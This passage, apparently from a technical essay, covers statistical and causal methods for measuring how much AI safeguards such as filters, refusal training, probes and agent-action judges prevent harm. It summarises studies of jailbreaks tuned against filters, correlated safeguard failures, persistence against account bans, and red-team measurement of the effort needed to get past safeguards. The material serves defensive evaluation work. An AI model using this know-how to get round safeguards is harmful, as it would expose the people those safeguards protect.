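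Another of their filters read the model's internal state and was good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the prompts the attacker had tuned against it. A filter's effect on a fixed list of requests can therefore be real but a poor guide to its effect on a determined attacker. The AI Security Institute recommends repeating safeguard tests regularly, because new jailbreaks appear after the first test.

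### How many trials?

A filter that works well produces few failures, so measuring its failure rate takes many trials. For a rate p that we want to know to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If p is 0.03 and d is 0.01, this gives 3.84 × 0.0291 / 0.0001, or about 1,100 independent trials. The effect in our example, 0.27, is easier to measure because it is large. With 1,000 trials in each arm, its margin of error is about 0.03.

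Many published tests use 100 requests. Three harmful answers out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. This range is a Wilson interval, the method Zhang and colleagues used, which works properly near 0% and 100%. The formula above is unsuitable for a test this small because it would give a range from −0.3% to 6.3%, and a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this kind of approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

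If a test finds no failures at all, we can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n trials without harm, to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / n

If 100 trials produce no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a harmful answer. Even then, the limit applies only to requests like the ones tested, and attackers look for requests that are different.

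### Twenty answers are not twenty requests

Sending each request several times separates the two meanings of "blocks 90%", but evaluators may then overstate the size of the test. Sending 100 requests 20 times each produces 2,000 answers, but if the model always treats a request the same way, the effective sample size is still only 100.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method that counts related answers as one observation if they agree completely and as closer to separate observations the less they agree. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, applies this method to repeated answers to the same prompt. It estimates uncertainty by drawing whole groups of answers at random instead of individual ones.

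A simple formula for the size of the correction appears in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). If m is the number of answers per group, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The ICC, or intra-cluster correlation, is 0 if answers to the same request agree no more often than answers to different requests, and 1 if they always agree. If the ICC is 0.5 and there are 20 answers per request, the factor is 10.5, so the 2,000 answers give the same precision as about 190 independent ones. To get the precision of 1,100 independent trials, the evaluator would need nearly 600 requests with 20 answers each.

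Whether we need this correction depends on what we are estimating. Our numerical example concerns a single request with fixed wording. If we only want to know about that request, 1,100 fresh runs of it are 1,100 independent trials. But they count as one cluster if we use them to draw conclusions about malware requests in general.

Requests can also cluster by topic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped general knowledge test questions into 14 subjects and compared models of similar rank. The correction for clustering was below 2 for the median pair of models, but it was 31.5 for one pair because those models differed mainly in certain subjects. Measurements of a filter that is strong on chemical weapons but weak on malware would also need a large correction.

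Evaluators can also model these sources of variation separately. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, shows how statistical models can estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source. This would help evaluators judge whether more requests or more runs of each request would improve their estimate of a filter's effect.

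### Mistakes by the judge

More trials don't help if the judge that labels the answers makes systematic mistakes. These mistakes don't necessarily cancel out when we subtract one arm from the other. Suppose the judge recognises every harmful answer but also labels one in ten of the model's refusals as harmful, and that it never makes this mistake with the filter's fixed block message. For 1,000 requests in each arm of our example, we expect:

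| | Filter off | Filter on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Refusals that the judge labels harmful | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Total that the judge reports | 370 | 37 | 333 |

The filter gets credit for preventing 63 harmful answers that never existed. Without the filter, the model would have refused those requests, but the judge would have mistaken the refusals for harmful answers. A judge that misses harmful answers makes the filter look less useful than it is.

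Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they regraded the same responses with a stricter judge. Attack success fell by 12.3 points on average without a defence, but by only 0.3 to 2 points with one defence that had already brought it close to zero. In a separate 
comparison, a defence lowered attack success under all four judges, but the success rates they gave for the same responses differed by a factor of two to four.

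People should therefore check a sample of the judge's labels from each arm separately and track the cases in which the judge gives no verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed report these abstentions separately from the judge's verdicts. If a judge tends to refuse to grade the worst answers, and the evaluator counts those answers as safe, the unguarded model will look safer than it is.

### The cost in harmless requests

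A filter that blocks everything would have the largest possible effect on harm, so the evaluator also has to run the on/off test on harmless requests and subtract the refusals that the model would have produced anyway. Sharma and colleagues reported a difference of this kind for their improved classifiers: 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations.

Of the two text guards that Zhang and colleagues tested, WildGuard blocked more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. It blocked all 100 plain harmful requests and 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones, while Llama Guard blocked 81 of the harmful requests and 1 of the harmless ones. On harmless requests chosen because they look suspicious, WildGuard blocked 78 and Llama Guard blocked 10. The same filter can therefore appear to block few harmless requests or most of them, depending on which ones the developer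 uses in the test.

Placed in front of Pixtral, WildGuard let through 9 fewer harmful answers per 100 harmful requests than Llama Guard did. If the measured rates held for a service that got 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, choosing WildGuard over Llama Guard would prevent 9 more harmful answers and block almost 1,200 more harmless requests.

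## Dividing the credit among several safeguards

Suppose a filter blocks a request for malware that the model would certainly have refused. Without the filter, the model would still refuse, and without the model's refusal training, the filter would still block the request. Neither safeguard therefore passes the test of making a difference, although the user would get the malware if both were removed.

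The filter gets no credit for such requests in an on/off test, because the test measures only what the filter adds to a model that already refuses most of them. That is the right measure for some decisions, but we can't use it to work out how much of a system's safety comes from each safeguard, because the results of testing each one separately don't add up to the total.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

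Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. If two rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the window would still have broken if only one had hit. The simple test then implies that neither throw broke it.

In pre-emption, one cause produces an effect before another can. Suzy's rock shatters the window, and Billy's flies through the empty frame a moment later. Nearly everyone says Suzy broke the window, although it would have broken without her. Such cases are a large part of why most specialists think the simple version of Lewis's theory needs repair.

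If an input filter blocks a request before the model starts, it pre-empts the model's refusal. If the filter runs after the model instead, the refusal pre-empts the filter. When the two run in parallel and both would stop the request, the case is closest to overdetermination.

People's intuitions are less clear about what prevented harm than about what caused it. Suppose a fielder catches a ball that is flying towards a window. If a brick wall stood between the fielder and the window, most people deny that the catch saved the window. If a second fielder stood there instead, and would certainly have caught the ball, many people say the first fielder saved it. It is hard to say whether trained refusals are more like the wall or the second fielder, and no test of the system would settle it.

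In logs, the safeguard that acts first gets the credit for a block, and the same is true in the share of refusals that Zhang and colleagues calculated for their guards. In our example, placing the filter after the model instead of before it cuts the filter's count from 90 blocks per 100 requests to 27, although three harmful answers get through in either order.

### Added first, added last, or averaged

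To divide the credit, we need to know the chance of harm for every combination of safeguards, including none. Suppose a model without refusal training always complies.

| Safeguards | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| The filter alone | 0.10 |
| Refusal training alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.03 |

Adding the filter lowers the chance of harm by 0.90 if the model has no other safeguard, but by only 0.27 if it already has refusal training. Refusal training lowers the chance by 0.70 on its own and by 0.07 if the filter is already in place.

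Together the two safeguards lower the chance of harm by 0.97. Their contributions sum to 1.60 when each is treated as added first, and to 0.34 when each is treated as added last. Both safeguards would stop the request with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The first sum is too high because it counts this overlap twice, and the second is too low because it leaves the overlap out.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, is the average contribution over all possible orders. With two safeguards there are two orders, so

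filter = (0.90 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.585

refusal training = (0.70 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.385

These do add up to 0.97. Each safeguard gets full credit for what it alone would have stopped, plus an equal share of the 0.63 overlap.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the units of neural networks, explains that no other method satisfies all four of the following conditions:

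- The shares add up to the total.
- Members that make the same contribution to every combination get the same share.
- A member that never contributes anything gets zero.
- If we divide two totals separately and add each member's shares, we get the same result as dividing the combined total.

For instance, a developer who divides the credit for malware and for weapons separately can simply add the shares.

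A company deciding whether to keep paying for the filter should use 0.27, because its model will still have refusal training. Someone who wants to put the filter in front of a model without that training, or who fears that attackers will find a way to make the model comply every time, should use 0.90. A developer who wants to relax the refusal training, perhaps because the model refuses too many harmless requests, should use 0.07. The Shapley values are useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a bonus shared by the team that built the filter and the team that trained the model.

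A safeguard that works well alone can still contribute nothing when it is added last. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One was a set of fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Adding rules for cloud services cut the share of dangerous actions that the rule set missed from 13.4% to 10.0%. But the new rules added nothing to any combination of three judges, because the judges already caught every action that the new rules caught.

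### Is the average any use?

The main objection to the Shapley value is that it doesn't describe the effect of any change someone could make. Removing the filter raises the chance of harm by 0.27 if the refusal training stays and by 0.90 if the training has already been removed. The filter's Shapley value of 0.585 is the average of these two increases and matches neither. Half of the weight in this average comes from comparing a system that has only the filter with one that has no safeguards, which hardly any developer would release.

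Shapley values can also be a bad guide for choosing safeguards. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses them to estimate how much each known attack helps developers make a model safer. It points out that these values rank individual items, while researchers often need to choose a set within a budget.

Suppose safeguards A and B both stop the same 80 of 100 harmful requests, and C stops the other 20. Their Shapley values are 40, 40 and 20 requests. If a company can afford only two safeguards and picks the two with the highest values, it gets A and B, which stop 80 requests, when A and C would have stopped all 100.

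In our example, the order matters only because we subtract. The filter cuts harm to a tenth whether we add it first (from 1.00 to 0.10) or last (from 0.30 to 0.03), and refusal training always cuts it to three tenths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes advantage of this kind of structure. It models risk as a product of several factors, so the Shapley value of each factor reduces to the logarithm of the amount by which that factor multiplies the risk. Applied to our example, this gives

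filter's share = ln(0.10) / ln(0.03) ≈ 0.66

The filter gets 0.66 of the credit and refusal training gets 0.34, whichever comes first. This split is valid only if the safeguards are independent, and the same proportional reduction can prevent very different amounts of harm. For 100 requests, the filter's tenfold reduction prevents 90 harmful answers if it comes first, but only 27 if it comes last, because refusal training has already prevented 70.

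To measure these contributions, testers also have to decide what replaces a safeguard when they remove it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested a gateway their group had built to screen the tool calls of AI agents. One of its stages judges only borderline inputs that earlier stages pass on. Switching this stage off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on what the gateway then did with those inputs.

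When they instead left the stage in place and held its verdict constant, they found that it could change at most 152 decisions. The rest of the gateway determined all the others. All 152 inputs were attacks, so a stage that always answered "attack" would have done at least as well on this test. Replacing the stage with a much stronger classifier made hardly any difference.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences, 16 of which had been evaluated by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions. Only one evaluation included a full explanation of what happened to the inputs that the missing part would have handled. The phrase "without this classifier" has the same ambiguity, which here changes the answer by a factor of more than fifty.

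### How nuclear engineers rank safeguards

Nuclear engineers also need to know which of a plant's many safeguards matter most. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines ways to measure this. *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, 1981) had already related reliability measures to values from game theory, the field that the Shapley value comes from.

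Regulators use importance measures to sort a plant's equipment into categories and decide which parts need special treatment. According to NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the usual measures are Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, and analysts occasionally use the Birnbaum measure. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, warns that the literature doesn't always define them consistently. The table applies common definitions to our example, with "harm" in place of a plant accident.

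| Measure | Definition | Filter | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | Chance of harm if the safeguard always fails, minus the chance if it never fails | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Risk achievement worth | Chance of harm if the safeguard always fails, divided by the present chance | 10 | 3.3 |
| Risk reduction worth | Present chance of harm, divided by the chance if the safeguard never fails | Infinite | Infinite |
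| Fussell-Vesely | Share of harm that involves a failure of the safeguard | 1 | 1 |

Risk achievement worth is another way to express what a safeguard contributes when added last. Removing the filter raises harm from 0.03 to 0.30, an increase of 0.27 or a factor of 10. DSI, an engineering software company, explains that this measure helps identify the parts that operators most need to keep from failing.

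The Birnbaum measure helps developers decide what to improve. PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis*, a software manual, recommends it when the same effort would lower any part's failure probability by the same amount. Lowering the filter's miss rate by one percentage point reduces the chance of harm by 0.003, while lowering the model's compliance rate by one point reduces it by 0.001. A developer should therefore work on the filter, even though it is already the better safeguard. But if the same effort would halve either rate, both choices would reduce the chance of harm equally.

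The last two measures in the table give both of our safeguards the same value. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* explains that the measure depends on minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause an accident. In our example, harm requires the filter to miss and the model to comply, so the only such set contains both failures.

Fussell-Vesely importance becomes useful when harm can occur in several ways. Suppose half of the harmful requests arrive as images, which our filter can't read. The chance of harm is 0.03 for text and 0.30 for images, or 0.165 on average. The filter's Fussell-Vesely importance falls to 0.015/0.165, or about 0.09, which is the share of the harm that comes from text it missed. Even a perfect text filter would leave the other 91%. The importance of refusal training stays at 1.

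All these measures describe the plant as it is or with one part changed, so the objection to averaging over orders doesn't apply to them. The NRC notes that they give different insights depending on how they are defined, and a panel of experts makes the final decision about each category. AI developers could likewise report several measures instead of a single share of the credit.

### When both safeguards miss the same requests

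So far we have assumed that the filter and the model fail independently. If they tend to fail together, harm is more common. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each safeguard fails, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and positive if they tend to coincide. Then

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In our example, p₁ is 0.1 and p₂ is 0.3. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance of harm is

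0.03 + 0.3 × √(0.09 × 0.21) ≈ 0.071

This moderate correlation more than doubles the harm, although each safeguard is as good as before when tested alone.

The correlation can't rise all the way to 1, because the two safeguards don't fail equally often. Yang gives the maximum. If p₁ is the smaller probability, it is

√(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

Here that is about 0.51. At the maximum, the model complies with every request the filter misses, so the chance of harm with both safeguards is 0.10, the same as with the filter alone.

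| Correlation | Harm with both safeguards | Filter added last | Refusal training added last | Shapley value of the filter | Shapley value of refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.270 | 0.070 | 0.585 | 0.385 |
| 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.229 | 0.029 | 0.564 | 0.364 |
| 0.51 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.350 |

The Shapley values hardly change, even though refusal training goes from stopping most of the requests that the filter misses to stopping none of them. Anyone who looked only at refusal training's Shapley value of 0.35 would think it still made the system much safer.

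Safeguards can fail together even if they have nothing in common. Suppose half of all harmful requests are easy to stop, and neither safeguard fails on them. On the other half, the filter misses with probability 0.2 and the model complies with probability 0.6, independently on each run. The average failure rates are still 0.1 and 0.3. But both safeguards fail on 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 of harmful requests, twice the share that independence would predict, and the correlation between their failures is about 0.22.

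### Seven safeguards on two small models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure whether safeguards around a language model fail together. They point out that this could refer to three different quantities:

- whether the same harmful goals succeed against two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each one
- whether two safeguards miss the same prompt
- how often an attacker succeeds against the complete system

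The formula for joint failure applies to two safeguards that read the same prompt. Attacking each safeguard separately doesn't measure how often both fail on the same prompt, because a prompt that gets past one might not get past the other. Even testing both on the same prompts doesn't show how the complete system will perform, because one safeguard can change the text that the next one reads.

Two of the seven safeguards were filters, one that looked for improbable wording and one that looked for unusual tokens. Two more were probes, simple classifiers that read the protected model's internal state. The other three were a guard model, a standing instruction that encouraged refusal, and a method that ran several altered copies of each prompt and took a vote. The attacks targeted both Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily.

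Two runs of the same automated attack on Vicuna tended to succeed on the same goals, with an average correlation of 0.620. Vicuna had no safeguard in either run, so this correlation reflects how much the goals differ in difficulty and how consistently the attack finds the easy ones. The failures of two safeguards would need to be clearly more correlated than this to show that the safeguards share a weakness.

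None did. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five exceeded 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the typical margin of error was more than six times that. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, because the guard blocked almost everything. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each goal succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

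The experiment found no sign that particular pairs of safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the difficulty of the goals would produce. The safeguards still weren't independent, since 0.585 is a high correlation. The cause of the correlation doesn't affect the joint failure rate, but it affects what a developer can do. Replacing one safeguard with another won't help much if some goals are easy to achieve under any safeguard.

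With identical prompts, the results mainly showed which safeguards had any effect. A filter and a probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those attempts would have failed anyway, so the pattern of successful attacks was almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965).

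The complete system let through 2.3% of attacks, too close to the guard model's 3% to tell them apart. Without the guard, the other six safeguards together let through 57.3%, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. In separate tests, 47.3% of goals had succeeded against all six, which is the rate we would expect for the six together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could also produce such a gap. If an attack succeeds on 74% of goals in each of two runs, and the runs' results have a correlation of 0.62, it succeeds both times on only about 67% of goals. Counting only the goals on which attacks succeed in every separate test therefore makes a stack of safeguards look better than it is, even if the safeguards do nothing.

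The interaction between safeguards is clearer for harmless requests. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone.

These results come from small models released in 2023 and may not hold for current ones. The method also needs safeguards that fail often. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 goals without safeguards, and the correlation between two such runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, which is too unstable to serve as a baseline. The method therefore doesn't work on the strong systems that developers most want to assess.

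### Do different kinds of safeguard fail differently?

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found more encouraging results when they compared a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's internal state with two external classifiers, which are separate language models. They ran all three on their recorded exchanges with attackers. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's scores was lower than the correlation between the two classifiers' scores. They conclude that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do.

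Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two external classifiers, even though the external pair costs more to run. The weights for each average were chosen on the same data used to measure success, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

A rank correlation compares how two classifiers rank all the exchanges, most of which both may catch easily. The classifiers could rank the exchanges differently and still miss the same few attacks. The improvement from combining them is better evidence that they miss different attacks.

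The two studies are consistent with each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that one pair of safeguards is less correlated than another, but both pairs may still be far from independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed asked whether any pair was more correlated than the baseline that arises with no safeguard. On Vicuna, their probes also blocked none of the attacks tuned against them, and two safeguards that block nothing fail on the same attacks. Anthropic's probe stopped nearly all the recorded attacks, but the people who produced them hadn't been trying to get past that probe.

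Yang's results suggest that the kind of safeguard matters, at least when nobody adapts to it. The test used 1,119 actions by AI agents, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

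Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairs that combined rules with a judge. Using judges from different companies made little difference to the correlation. Yang doesn't claim that rules and judges are independent, because the planned statistical tests failed to show it. On dangerous commands collected by another team, where every safeguard missed most cases, the misses of rules and judges were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Much of that overlap came from some commands being harder than others.

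Even safeguards that fail independently may not protect much. In one set of actions, mostly involving cloud services, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. An attacker who knows the rules can also deliberately avoid them, which none of the attacks in this test did.

The most likely explanation for all three results is that safeguards that work differently miss different requests when the requests are fixed, and that this advantage shrinks when attackers adapt to both safeguards. To test this, a developer could record which prompts a strong probe and a strong external classifier each miss, first on a fixed set and then while people attack the two together. The developer should also run every prompt without safeguards, so that neither safeguard is credited with stopping prompts the model would have refused anyway.

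## From blocked requests to harm prevented

So far we have counted harmful answers, but people want filters to prevent damage, meaning that someone uses an answer to hurt other people or themselves. A harmful answer may not lead to damage, for example if it contains malware that doesn't run or that exploits a flaw the target has already fixed. Damage can also happen after a block, because the user can try again, ask another company's model or find a similar program on a website.

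### With and without the answer

Let g be the chance that a user gets a harmful answer. Let s be the chance that someone who has the answer causes damage, and b the chance that someone without it causes the same damage using other tools. The overall chance of damage is

g × s + (1 − g) × b

If the filter lowers g and leaves s and b unchanged, then

reduction in the chance of damage = reduction in g × (s − b)

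Suppose s is 0.10 and b is 0.06 (both numbers are invented). If 1,000 people each send our request once, the filter blocks 900 requests and prevents 270 harmful answers. But it prevents damage in only about 11 cases (270 × (0.10 − 0.06)), or one for every 83 blocks. If other tools worked as well as the model, s and b would be equal, and the same 900 blocks would prevent no damage.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should focus on measuring "harmful capability uplift", which they define as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. In our formula, this is roughly s − b. The AI Security Institute made a similar comparison in a study of fraud, grading whether models gathered relevant information more effectively than a basic web search. This shows whether the models' answers were better than the search results,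 but not whether anyone would have committed more fraud with them.

A model's answers can be informative without making damage much more likely. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the uplift in information as large, but the uplift over the full chain of steps as low and uncertain. A filter that stops many informative answers may therefore reduce the chance of an attack only slightly. Even a slight reduction could justify the filter, since a small change in the chance of a pandemic matters a great deal.

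The value of b also depends on other companies. If a blocked user can get the same answer from a rival's unfiltered model, our filter prevents very little harm. If the rival installs a good filter too, b falls and our filter prevents more. Two filters inside one system usually reduce each other's effect, because each leaves less for the other to stop.

### What persistence does

The filter cuts the chance of getting a harmful answer by 90% for someone who tries once, but by only 22% for someone prepared to make 50 independent tries. It raises the expected number of tries needed for a success, 1/p, tenfold, from about 3 to about 33, so someone willing to make 50 tries will usually still succeed.

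Most people wouldn't try 50 times. Suppose a user gives up with probability 0.2 after each failure. If p is the chance that one try succeeds, the chance that this user eventually gets a harmful answer is

p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

This is 0.68 without the filter and 0.13 with it, a cut of about 80%.

A developer can also limit the number of tries, for example by closing an account after ten blocks. Suppose each try with the filter on ends in a block with probability 0.90 and in a harmful answer with probability 0.03. We can ignore refusals because they don't count towards the limit. The chance that a block comes before a harmful answer is then 0.90/0.93, or about 0.968, and the chance of ten blocks before the first harmful answer is 0.968¹⁰, or about 0.72. The user therefore gets a harmful answer with probability 0.28.

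A second account gives the user ten more chances to be blocked, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. People do open second accounts. OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a lawsuit described by Michigan Public (2026), she opened another account after the closure and continued her conversations with ChatGPT.

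| User | Harmful answer without the filter | Harmful answer with the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries once | 0.30 | 0.03 | 90% |
| Gives up with probability 0.2 after each failure | 0.68 | 0.13 | 80% |
| Tries up to 50 times | 1.00 | 0.78 | 22% |
| Tries up to 50 times, but loses the account after ten blocks | 1.00 | 0.28 | 72% |
| The same, with a second account | 1.00 | 0.48 | 52% |

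All five rows describe the same filter, so a developer can't say how many users it stops without knowing what they do after being blocked. The developer can count repeated requests in its own logs but can't see when someone switches to another company's model.

### When delay is enough

Whether 33 tries are a serious obstacle depends on how long each one takes. The filter adds about half an hour if the user can simply press a button once a minute, but about a month if every try requires a new way to disguise the request that takes a day to develop.

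A delay can prevent harm even if the user doesn't give up. A person in a short crisis may no longer want to hurt themselves the next day. The owner of a vulnerable server may install an update before the attacker has working malware. Repeated blocks also give the developer time to notice the user. But if an attacker has no deadline and nobody uses the extra time, the filter only delays the harm.

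*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates how long a developer has to respond after someone releases a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit because people need a long time to carry out an attack. A developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month therefore stays below the limit. The three months come from illustrative settings, and the argument fails if someone can cause the damage in a few days.

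### From effort to expected damage

The simulation is based on what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates how much more damage people could do with an AI assistant than without it, given the time it takes to get past the safeguards. They apply it to novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

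The model needs the number of attempts per year (a), the expected damage from each success (D), and the chance that someone who invests time t will succeed, p(t). People invest different amounts of time, which the model describes with a probability density f(t). The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people invest each amount of time.

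The first step is to calculate R for a world without the assistant, using experts' estimates of the success curve, p(t). (The published formula uses the curve for an assistant without safeguards here, apparently by mistake.) The second step is to calculate R for an assistant without safeguards, using a new curve that experts estimate from tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.

The third step adds the safeguards. Suppose a novice with the unguarded assistant makes Q useful requests per week, so r requests take r/Q weeks. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes E(r) additional weeks, then

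p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) weeks = p without safeguards, after r/Q weeks

The novice gets the same help and has the same chance of success but needs more time, and some people will have given up by then.

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year, spending 4 weeks on half of them and 12 weeks on the other half. Getting past the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, so someone gets as much done in 4 weeks with the guarded assistant as in 2 weeks with the unguarded one, and as much in 12 weeks as in 6. Suppose also that the chance of success with the unguarded assistant is 2% after 2 weeks and 8% after 6. These numbers are our own assumptions and don't come from Clymer and colleagues.

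| | Success after 4 weeks | Success after 12 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 8% | 5 |

The safeguards prevent 5 successful attacks a year, but there are still 2.5 more with the guarded assistant than there would be with no assistant. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as this difference multiplied by the damage per success. A developer can use it to judge whether the product is safe enough to release. To measure what the safeguards achieve, we have to compare the second and third rows instead.

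### What the model measures and what it assumes

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring E(r) with a red team, a group the developer pays to try to get past the safeguards. Each member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many that member has obtained after each hour of work. Each answer scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer).

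Real account bans would interrupt this test too often, so the developer tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to get a new one to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. The developer then combines the members' results and extrapolates to larger numbers of requests.

Of the model's inputs, the safeguard test measures only E(r). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage per success, how much time people will put in, and how likely they are to succeed without AI. They also have to use capability tests to work out the chance of success with an unguarded assistant and the rate of useful requests. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

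They also list six simplifying assumptions. They admit that some are false, but say developers can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, so the assistant doesn't attract new attackers and the safeguards don't deter anyone from starting. Another is that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant has safeguards.

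The second assumption can understate the risk. Suppose getting past the safeguards takes five times as long as the work itself. Someone who spends 12 weeks then gets only 2 weeks' worth of help, and their modelled chance of success is 2%, compared with 4% in our table for the same person without any assistant. Some people might waste their time this way, but a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant. A cautious developer should therefore never estimate the chance of success with the guarded assistant as lower than the chance without it.

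The model also fits our malware example poorly, because one harmful answer is enough to cause the damage. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

Later risk models for cyber attacks include more ways AI can affect risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates increases in the chance that an attack succeeds from increases in the number of attacks and the size of the victims. A filter could affect all three. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the same approach starts from a baseline of attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how AI changes each factor, and a simulation carries their uncertainty through to the total. This makes the uncertainty visible, but the estimates still depend on the experts' judgment.

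### Ten thousand blocks

Estimates of totals can be much firmer than claims about single requests. Suppose our filter blocks 10,000 requests, and the model would have had a 0.3 chance of complying with each. The expected number of harmful answers is 3,000. If the chances are independent, the standard deviation is

√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46

The number of requests leading to harmful answers would have been within 100 of 3,000 with probability about 0.97. The chance for each request is still 0.3, though, and we can't infer from the total which requests would have led to a harmful answer, or whether there is any fact about which ones. On Lewis's account, even "between 2,900 and 3,100 would have led to harmful answers" is false, since the number might have fallen outside that range. But a developer deciding whether to keep the filter only needs to know that a number in that range was very likely.

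The range is narrow only if the requests are independent. Suppose a server setting affects them all, so that the model's chance of complying would have been the same for every request, either 0.25 or 0.35 with equal probability. The expected total is still 3,000, but the actual total would almost certainly have been near 2,500 or 3,500.

The 0.3 is also uncertain. If it comes from 1,000 test runs, its standard error is about 0.0145, which adds an uncertainty of 145 harmful answers to the total, about three times the 46 from chance alone. Combining the two gives a 95% range of roughly 2,700 to 3,300 harmful answers.

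A total of 3,000 harmful answers may also involve far fewer than 3,000 people. Suppose every user tries up to 50 times and stops after the first harmful answer. With the filter on, each user makes 26 tries on average, and the filter blocks about 23.5 of them, so the 10,000 blocks come from about 430 people. Nearly all of these people would have got a harmful answer without the filter, and about 93 don't get one with it. If each harmful answer raises the chance of damage by 0.04, as before, the 10,000 blocks prevent about four cases of damage.

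### One injury in court

A court has to decide about a single injury, and it usually starts by asking whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). If the defendant should have had a filter on and didn't, the injured person has to make a failure claim and, in a civil case, normally has to show that it is more likely true than false (the balance of probabilities).

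The filter's 0.9 chance of blocking the request easily meets this standard, but the claim is about the injury. If there is a 0.5 chance that a blocked user would have caused the same injury some other way, the chance that the filter would have prevented the injury is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the claim fails.

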